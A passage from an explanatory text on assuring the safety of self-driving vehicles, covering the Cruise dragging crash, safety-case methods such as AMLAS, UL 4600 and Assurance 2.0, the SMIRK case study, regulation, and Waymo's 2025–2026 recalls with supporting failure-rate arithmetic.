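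The *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary, describes the company's graded scheme for handling malfunctions. A car with a harmless fault could finish its shift, and one with a tolerable fault could complete its trip under stricter limits. More serious faults required the car to pull over, to slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, or to stop quickly in its lane. This scheme is sensible if the car correctly identifies its situation.

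### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco misidentified its situation. A human driver in the next lane had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody inside. It braked too late and hit her at about 30 km/h. The company commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the timings from both parts:

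| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision but places it on the side of the car |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
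| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. According to Exponent, she was so close to the car before the impact that its lidar could detect little more than a raised leg. The software therefore located her incorrectly and classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but the side-impact classification made it try to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it drove on.

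Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so the crash is a good example of a functional insufficiency. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout the dragging, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Only the wheel monitor helped. It had no information about a person, but it ended a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 30 metres.

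The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute but lost her about two seconds before the impact. After that, it recognised her only intermittently. A rule that nearby pedestrians do not vanish could have prevented the car from moving again. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

Koopman also warns that the report is probably as favourable to Cruise as possible, and Cruise redacted much of the technical part. Even so, Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

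A single crash does not show that pulling over is usually wrong. A car that stays in its lane can block an ambulance or cause another collision. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars influenced the design. But he thinks a short wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision with an unidentified object. In this case, the assistants connected within five seconds of the impact.

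## Building the safety case

The taxi company now has an ODD, datasets, a trained network, test results and monitors, but it still has to explain why these make the taxi safe enough to carry passengers. It does so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for the taxi in one city therefore does not cover the same taxi in another.

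A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the network misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000". Evidence is a document or a result, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, to use a test report to support a claim about the road, someone must give reasons to think that the pedestrians in the test resemble those the taxi will meet.

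Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Separate boxes hold the context and the assumptions. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that such a diagram gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Some companies also draw it only to document decisions they have already made.

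### An argument for the taxi

The company's top claim is that, within its ODD, the taxi causes at most one serious pedestrian collision in ten million hours by failing to brake. As before, the numbers are illustrative. The argument for this claim is a multiplication:

0.01 encounters per hour × 1/10,000 missed by the network × 1/10 of those also missed by the lidar brake = 10⁻⁷ per hour

It rests on several assumptions about the ODD. The taxi must need to brake for a pedestrian no more than once per 100 hours. The written limits must also match the conditions in which the company tested. The remaining claims need evidence:

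| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the ODD | Coverage of attribute pairs, numbers of different people, label audits | The list of attributes omits umbrellas |
| The training was sound | Log of every version tried, comparison of random seeds | The car runs different parameters from those in the log |
| The network misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 independent encounters without a miss | The labellers overlooked the same people as the network |
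| The lidar brake catches at least 90% of these misses | 29 independent misses, all caught | Spray is rarer in the tests than on the road |
| The taxi stops when it leaves its ODD | Tests of each monitor, including its delay | Dirt blocks the rain sensor |

The claims about data and training are not part of the multiplication. The safety case includes them because suitable data and careful training make a test result more convincing, especially for conditions the test hardly covers.

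The figure of 29 comes from the zero-failure rule, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Waiting for 29 misses would take about 290,000 encounters, so the company will have to stage most of them. As often happens in a safety case, the company then needs another claim, that the staged misses resemble those on the road.

### The six stages of AMLAS

A company can build much of this argument during development instead of writing it at the end. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a template argument that engineers complete with their own documents, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

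In the first stage, the company decides what the learned component has to contribute to the vehicle's safety, without yet specifying a network or a score. For example, it might require the camera component to detect pedestrians in time for the taxi to stop, with some allowance for the lidar brake. AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle as given, so a company that has underestimated how often its taxis encounter pedestrians can follow AMLAS perfectly and still have an unsafe taxi.

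The second stage turns this requirement into measurable ones, which must cover performance and robustness. Experts can review the translation, or engineers can simulate a component that meets the requirements exactly and observe how the vehicle behaves. The taxi's network must detect pedestrians from 22 metres away on dry roads, but the ODD also permits 50 km/h in light rain. If the wet road reduces braking from 7 to 5 m/s², the network must detect them from about 27 metres. A simulated taxi that detects everyone at exactly 22 metres would hit people in the rain, so the company needs a second requirement for wet roads.

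The third stage covers the dataset, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Developers divide it into development data, internal test data and verification data, and log how they obtained the data. In the fourth stage, they train several candidate networks, compare them on the internal test data and record the reasons for their choices.

In the fifth stage, verification, people who did not develop the network test it on data the developers have never seen. They can also use mathematical proofs, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that these may have little practical meaning. For example, a proof that the output stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 does not show how the network performs in rain.

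In the last stage, engineers install the network in the vehicle, test the two together and record the errors they expect. The vehicle must detect these errors and respond acceptably. The guidance gives the example of a pedestrian detector with 80% accuracy. The system corrects the detector's errors by taking the majority result over several frames. If errors were independent, the majority over five frames would be right 94% of the time. Because errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, the safety case must include the measured accuracy of the majority result.

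AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly networks that finish learning before they enter service. Hawkins and colleagues leave most operational evidence to other guidance. Chen and colleagues add that much of the work is manual and that suitable evidence, such as an assessment of data quality, is expensive to produce.

### What the other frameworks add

UL 4600, the American standard for evaluating autonomous products, applies to the whole vehicle and the organisation behind it. It requires a safety case that also covers issues including maintenance, remote support and passenger behaviour. The standard provides long lists of prompts to help engineers identify hazards they might have forgotten, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim still holds. The taxi company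 might track how often its lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable accident rate, so two companies can both comply while setting quite different targets.

ISO/PAS 8800 connects the safety argument for an AI component to the older car standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains that the network itself comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary software that prepares its input stays under ISO 26262, even if it belongs to the same AI system. An error in the program that resizes the taxi's camera images and an error in the network therefore need different kinds of evidence, although either can make the taxi miss the same pedestrian.

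A simple monitor can take over a complex network's safety requirements only if it can intervene for every way the network can fail. The taxi's lidar brake in the case study does not meet this condition because spray can make it fail too, so the network must still meet part of the safety requirements.

Assurance 2.0, developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets stricter requirements for the reasoning. It permits five kinds of argument step. An engineer can make a vague claim concrete, replace a claim with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate it from other claims, or support it with evidence. Each step needs a side claim to justify it. For example, if the company replaces "the taxi is safe for pedestrians" with "at most one serious collision in ten million hours", it must explain why that rate is acceptable.

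Engineers must also look for defeaters, reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. The last column of the taxi's table lists five. The company must either refute each defeater, for instance by having a second team label the images from scratch, or record it as a remaining risk and justify accepting it. The aim is a case so well tested that no credible new information would overturn it, though a company cannot easily tell when it has achieved this.

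### SMIRK, a complete public example

Most companies keep their safety cases secret. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is an exception. Researchers and engineers in Sweden applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake, and published the software, the data and all 34 documents that the method requires. SMIRK is a Level 1 system and exists only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images unlike the training data, to prevent braking for objects that are not people.

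The safety case is long even though the team chose a very narrow ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

All images came from the simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios, which varied the speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios contained simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and kept a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker for the final verification, which a separate company led. These are the results on 208,884 verification images:

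| Measure | Required | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the system needs the anomaly detector. The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it also caused 2,762 additional misses.

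The team concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the reported figures do not support this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and the measured rate was 2.3%. The results table lists a limit of 3% instead, and the paper does not explain the change.

The averages also obscure a more serious weakness in detecting the road worker. He accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, although the paper names children as the most difficult group. Within 50 metres, at least 2,591 of the 2,927 misses must have been of him, because the boy accounts for 249 and the woman for at most 87. Each figure appeared in the same scenarios, so the system missed the road worker in roughly 9% of his images at this range, more than the 7% allowed overall. The system was also required to detect pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but none of the three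 figures in the training data was a road worker, and the anomaly detector apparently treated him as something other than a person. By design, an object that the detector rejects once stays rejected, so a single error can last for the whole encounter.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK began to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s, although it had about a second to brake. Both scenarios counted as passes because SMIRK was only required to start braking. SMIRK never braked for any of the simple shapes.

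The team admits several other gaps. The simulated scenes contain little that resembles a person, so the low rate of false braking may not hold on real roads. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes share another. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within ten metres. When it rejects an image, the system does not brake and leaves the driver in control, which would not work in a driverless taxi.

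SMIRK should still count as a success for open safety cases. Outsiders can find these problems only because the team published results for each group and each distance.

### Linking concerns to mitigations

Evidence that a company has taken a safety measure is much weaker than evidence that the measure works. Germany's KI Absicherung project, in which carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked on pedestrian detection from 2019 to 2022, developed a procedure for producing evidence that measures work. The project started with the known weaknesses of neural networks, including those described by Willers and colleagues and by Sämann and colleagues, and collected possible remedies for each.

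Four specialists then work together. A method developer proposes a remedy, such as training on images with artificial rain to make the network less brittle. A test engineer designs a test to measure its effect, and a data engineer checks whether there are enough suitable images for a statistically meaningful result. A safety engineer decides whether the result belongs in the safety case. If the remedy does not work well enough, the group combines it with another or tries a different one.

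The project sorted the resulting evidence by what it can show:

| Kind of evidence | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Remaining failure rate | Misses in 30,000 encounters |
| Size of a known weakness | Additional misses when engineers add rain to the images |
| Effect of a measure in development | Fewer misses after training on more umbrellas |
| Effect of a measure while driving | Share of the network's misses that the lidar catches |

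The last three kinds matter because nobody can test enough to establish the first directly. They can also reveal unexpected weaknesses. In one analysis, researchers plotted how well a network recognised people against their size in the image. Large figures should have been easy to recognise, but some had low scores, and several of these were people on bicycles. The engineers could then investigate cyclists as a group.

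One example from the project shows how much a safety case may depend on the rest of the system. The network must make confident, correct detections for 95% of inputs, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. If the other 5% were misses, the taxi's second layer could let through only one in 5,000 of them for the whole system to stay within its limit. The researchers believe that a convincing case is possible, but only if a company admits the network's weaknesses in the design and society has agreed on an acceptable risk, which they regard as an open problem.

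### Safety cases since 2025

Recent work has extended safety cases to newer kinds of driving software. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one for SimLingo, a vision-language-action network that drives in the CARLA simulator and takes instructions in ordinary language. These instructions create a hazard that a pedestrian detector does not have, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

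The researchers combined possible malfunctions with nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out the consequences. They also listed what should happen when an instruction is safe. From this work they made two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. The templates are a sensible start, but one reason the researchers give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator, which helps the benchmark score and has little to do with safety. The case applies only to simulated driving with a single camera, so it does not support a claim about real roads.

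Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the end-to-end developer Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to a whole self-driving vehicle. They divide the case into requirements, testing and operation after release, and examine each step under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment. Engineers enter the claims in spreadsheets, and software can later draw the diagrams from them. The researchers hope that this will make the case complete. The headings should prevent some omissions, but engineers can still fail to list a specific item, such as an umbrella.

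Other proposals concern how to organise the argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates arguments about the vehicle from those about the development process, compliance with rules, the context and the soundness of the case itself. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) makes the argument part of development from the start. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error, which the original AMLAS hardly covers. These papers have made it clearer what a safety case should contain, but they provide much less evidence that cars with better safety cases have fewer accidents.

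### Objections and replies

Critics object that a company trying to show its product is safe will tend to choose evidence that fits. SMIRK illustrates how easily this happens, even in an open research project with separate testers. The looser limit, the collisions that counted as passes and the overlooked road worker all favoured the conclusion that the system was safe. Defeaters are meant to counter this bias, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias remains a problem in Assurance 2.0. Companies would probably reduce it more by setting the limits and groups before testing and paying an outside team to look for reasons to reject the case.

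Doubt about the argument itself is harder to deal with. Suppose the taxi company is 99% sure that its reasoning is right and the collision rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour. If there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked something and the true rate is 10⁻⁴, the expected rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is eleven times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong, which nobody can measure. Supporters of safety cases reply that the doubt exists whether or not a company writes it down, and that a written argument at least gives others something to criticize. This is a good reason to require safety cases, but it doesn't make the risk figure in their main claim trustworthy.

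Unknown situations raise a related problem, since no one can collect evidence about an event that no one has imagined. The company can estimate from its recordings how often new kinds of event still appear, and it can limit the harm these events might cause by starting with a few taxis on easy streets. A safety case that includes both the estimate and the limit on the number of taxis can support a claim about a small, supervised service, which is weaker than the company would like but easier to defend.

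Frequent software releases create a more practical difficulty. Ullrich and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a pretrained network changes its parameters and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. If the taxi company retrains its network every week, it cannot repeat three million hours of driving for each release, and repeatedly testing on the old recordings gradually makes them a less independent test.

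A new network invalidates the measured miss rate, the share of misses that the lidar catches and any monitor that relies on the network's internal features. The definition of the ODD, the label audits and the braking tests remain valid. If the company links every claim to its evidence and every piece of evidence to a software version, a program can list the evidence that the company has to renew. AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A company that cannot renew the evidence in a week should release less often.

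### What the law requires

Regulators increasingly require the substance of a safety case, though not always under that name. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a manufacturer must document its safety concept and declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority examines this documentation and audits the manufacturer's safety management. The broader UN rules on automated driving, approved in June 2026, explicitly include a safety case in the assessment, alongside audits, physical tests and monitoring in service.

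The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer has to explain its safety concept, support it with analyses and tests, and operate a safety management system, and the authority checks all three. The regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The taxi company's limit is the same number but applies only to serious collisions with pedestrians, most of which would not be fatal. The high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to these vehicles, because the Act leaves these vehicles to the legislation on vehicle approval.

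Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It leaves the detailed evidence requirements for authorisation to secondary legislation. For trials, the government's code of practice already advises organisations to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version, but the code is not law.

American federal law has relied on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet safety standards. It has not required government approval before sale or imposed a general duty to produce a safety case. In January 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and safety management. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed making a safety case part of the application for a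 driverless permit.

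## Changing the operating conditions after release

A safety case describes one version of the taxi in one city at one time. Once the taxis carry passengers, the streets change, the company updates its software, and the fleet meets situations that were missing from the tests. The company therefore repeats a loop for as long as the service runs:

1. Collect reports of errors, near misses and unusual events.
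2. Restrict operation where the error could happen again.
3. Find out whether the fault lies in the ODD, the data, the network or a monitor.
4. Correct the fault.
5. Retest the corrected system.
6. Widen the operating conditions again in stages.

It makes sense to restrict operation before the diagnosis is complete, because a company can withdraw its taxis from a district within hours but may need weeks to find the cause of a problem.

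Suppose a taxi in moderate rain brakes very late for a man under a low umbrella, and only because its lidar detects him. The same near miss could have several causes:

| Where the fault lies | What the engineers find | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The limits permit heavier rain than the company tested | Lower the limit for rain |
| Data | The training images contain hardly any umbrellas | Record more people with umbrellas |
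| Network | The training images contain many umbrellas, but the network still misses such people | Change the image size, the loss or the architecture |
| Monitor | A dirty rain sensor gave too low a reading | Compare the sensor with the weather service |

Several of these can be true at once. If the engineers add umbrella images and the retrained network still misses people like him in new recordings, missing data was probably not the whole problem.

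### What a fleet can notice

The taxis cannot report a pedestrian whom all their sensors missed, so the company also needs reports from passengers, remote operators, residents and the police. Even with perfect reporting, misses are too rare to monitor. A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, must brake for pedestrians ten times a day in total. If the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the fleet has one miss in about 1,000 days. These numbers are again illustrative.

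The company therefore has to monitor something more frequent, such as late detections. Suppose the network normally detects 1% of these pedestrians late, or three a month in 300 encounters. If the company investigates whenever it counts eight or more late detections in a month, it will have a false alarm in about 1.2% of ordinary months. If the true rate triples to nine a month, the company has a 68% chance of noticing in the first month, but a smaller increase could go unnoticed for much longer.

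### Distribution shift over time

One reason for such an increase is distribution shift, in which the system's inputs change over time because the road environment or the sensors change. A rental company may introduce a new kind of scooter overnight, and a camera lens may become scratched over several years. People may also learn that the taxis always stop and start stepping out in front of them. If this doubles the rate of encounters to one per 50 hours, the expected collision rate also doubles, even though the network is as good as before.

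Some shifts change only how often a condition occurs, and therefore how much its miss rate affects the overall rate. Suppose the network misses 0.5 pedestrians in 10,000 in dry weather and 5 in 10,000 in rain. If 10% of encounters happen in rain, the overall rate is 0.95 in 10,000, just within the taxi's limit of 1 in 10,000. If that share rises to 20% in a wet autumn, the overall rate rises to 1.4 in 10,000, above the limit. The company can calculate this from its existing test results and a weather record, without any new images.

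Other shifts change what a condition looks like to the camera. If transparent ponchos become popular, or a repair shop fits a slightly different windscreen, the old figure of 5 in 10,000 for rain may no longer apply. Reweighting cannot correct this, so the company has to record and label new encounters and may also have to retrain the network.

### Retesting after a change

How much evidence the company must renew depends on what it changed:

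| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian network | Miss rate, results for slices such as children at night, share of misses that the lidar catches, confidence thresholds, monitors that use the network's features, tests of the whole car |
| New planning software | Number of encounters per hour, required detection distance, tests of the whole car |
| New camera | Everything that depends on its images, including the network's results |
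| New district | Coverage of the data, map, miss rate in the new places, number of encounters per hour |

Before approving a retrained network, engineers should compare it with the old version encounter by encounter, because two versions with the same overall score can miss different people. Suppose both versions miss three people in the same 30,000 recorded encounters. They may have missed the same three, or the new version may have detected those three and missed three others. The engineers should look for a pattern in any new misses.

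Developers should also keep a collection of past failures and run every new version of the network on it. Passing this test shows that a known error has not returned in the same form. Developers cannot estimate the overall miss rate from this test, because they have already used those scenes to improve the network.

A staged release limits the damage if the tests have missed something. But if five of the 100 taxis run the new version for a month, they will have only about 15 relevant encounters. That may be enough to reveal a gross fault, such as braking for every puddle, but not to show that the new version meets a limit of one miss in 10,000.

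### Flood water in San Antonio

Waymo's recalls show how this loop works in a real fleet. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and provide a remedy. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or setting new limits on where they drive.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. The trade publication TTNews reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas.

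Waymo restricted its service the same day and four days later decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company narrowed the ODD by using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The agency accepted this as an interim remedy, but in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it required an amended report describing the final remedy.

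The restriction was a good first response because it reduced the danger before a software correction was ready. It makes the cars encounter fewer floods, but a car that still encounters one is as likely to drive into the water as before. Flash floods are also hard to forecast street by street, so the company has to exclude many dry roads to avoid a few flooded ones.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years, but the company opened these trips to the public only in November 2025, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The main events of the following year were:

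| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 20 April onwards | Waymo reviews these events and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
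| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | It begins to update their software |
| 25 June | It begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars the driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for 4,488 vehicles |

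The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo says the possible reasons for them are that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition of cones and signs would address the first fault, but a car with the second may recognise the cones and still drive between them.

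Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the report it submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The software now recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones, its handling of planned closures and its remote assistance. Neither version includes test results, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was when the cars returned. The return was probably gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) was still reporting its start in late July.

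#### How long a quiet period must last

The 13 entries in April and May fall on only three dates. Cars with the same software that meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, so the seven entries on 18 May are closer to one independent event than to seven. Neighbouring video frames in a test set pose a similar problem.

Three bad days between 11 April and 18 May come to roughly one every 13 days. If the remedy had changed nothing and the cars had driven as much on freeways as before, the chance of t days without an entry would have been

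P(no entry in t days) = e^(−t/13)

This probability is about 50% for the nine days between the first updates and the return to freeways, and falls to 5% only after about 39 days. The company had restricted freeway driving during those nine days, so it presumably based its decision to resume mainly on simulation, recordings and supervised tests. With fewer cars on the freeway after the return, a quiet period would have had to last even longer to be convincing.

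#### The November restriction

According to the recall notice for the autumn incidents, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

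California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its restriction applies to the permits for both the public service and driverless tests (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume the driverless service, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

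Waymo stopped freeway driving outside California too. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By 30 November, the company still had no final remedy for closed lanes, so it had returned to the narrower ODD.

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, had already criticised Waymo's repeated quick fixes after the June recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he notes that Waymo apparently took no immediate action after the first Phoenix entry on 11 April. The events of the autumn make his criticism of the construction remedy look justified. His criticism seems less fair in the case of the flooded road, because Waymo restricted operation within a day and did not present this as the final remedy.

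### The school-bus remedy

Waymo dealt with an earlier problem involving school buses mainly by changing its software. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The feature caused no known problem of this kind until a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

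This is a good argument for retesting the whole car after changing one component. The new prediction method may well have scored better than the old one in its own tests, and the feature for priority vehicles was unchanged, but the combination caused dangerous behaviour. A test with a stationary school bus could have revealed it, provided the engineers ran the test long enough to see whether the car stayed stopped.

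Through its monitoring, Waymo found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company distributed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It later linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour but no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

Whether the correction worked was disputed from the start. Waymo believed it made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. However, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these cars may still have had the old version, because Waymo took almost two weeks to update the fleet.

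That explanation cannot account for violations a year later. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a remedy was adequate, into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that most of the violations happened after the company had reported the remedy as complete. The query does not yet establish that the correction failed. The correction may have removed the fault that Waymo described, while a different fault made the cars pass buses. The danger to children getting off the bus is the same in either case, but engineers need to know whether the original fault remained or a different one was responsible.

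The Austin school district had also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave. This limit would have resembled the response to the flood, because school locations and timetables are known in advance. The recall report mentions no such restriction. Waymo would have lost some trips at busy times, but the restriction would have reduced the danger whatever the cause.

### What the recall reports establish

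The field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three recall reports. The reports describe what the cars did, and sometimes which decision went wrong, but do not mention training data or neural networks.

| Case | What Waymo reported | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | The car detected the water and drove on more slowly | Whether it underestimated the depth or had an unsuitable rule for stopping |
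| Closed lanes | The cars failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to other hazards, or both | Whether the training data lacked such zones |
| School buses | A new prediction method triggered an existing feature | Whether the predictions came from a badly trained network |

A lack of training images with unusual arrangements of cones is a plausible explanation for the behaviour at the closed lanes, but an outdated map or a badly chosen weight in the planning software could also have caused it. More images would help only with the first cause. The flood case fits a simple failure of perception even less well, because the car did detect the hazard.

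Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned a collision at a junction. A car had followed a police officer's directions there until something temporarily hid the officer from view. The software may then have discarded the officer's signal, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded a woman's earlier positions. The published description is consistent with this guess but does not confirm it. Waymo completed an update for the problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

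### Fewer crashes and a recurring failure

Waymo defends its record with a comparison between its cars and human drivers. Rivers quotes its claim that the cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes. Comparisons of this kind rest on a ratio:

relative crash rate = (fleet's crashes ÷ fleet's distance) ÷ (human drivers' crashes ÷ their distance)

A relative rate of 0.05 means 95% fewer crashes. The crash data for automated cars come from reports that companies must submit to NHTSA, and the data for human drivers come mostly from police records. Analysts have to match the places and types of road, because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile driven than city centres. They also have to allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Underreporting matters much less for serious crashes, which are difficult to hide.

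The uncertainty in the estimated reduction depends on the number of crashes. Suppose the fleet had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40. The reduction is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 99%. If the human benchmark were twice the true figure, the reduction would still be 90%. Moderate errors in the benchmark therefore cannot account for a difference this large, though they could easily account for one of 20%.

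Deaths are harder to compare. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect two or three over 200 million. Even a fleet no safer than these drivers would have about a 9% chance of driving that far without a death.

Using the average human driver as the benchmark is also open to criticism, because that average includes drunk and exhausted people and old cars without automatic braking. This is a low standard for a new car with expensive sensors. Waymo replies that its cars make roads safer precisely because they avoid crashes caused by impairment, distraction and error. That is a good argument that the service reduces harm today, since its passengers would otherwise share the road with these drivers, but a weaker argument that the company has taken reasonable care. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and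 two federal agencies are investigating the circumstances of that crash, regardless of the fleet's average.

#### Why the average barely moves

A low crash rate is quite compatible with a dangerous error that keeps recurring. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres, over which human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes, and it has one. Its cars also enter closed lanes 100 times, and each entry has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash. The entries add

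100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 expected crashes

The reduction in serious crashes falls from 95% to 94.5%, a change too small to detect in the statistics. Even with a one in 100 chance per entry, the fleet would have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

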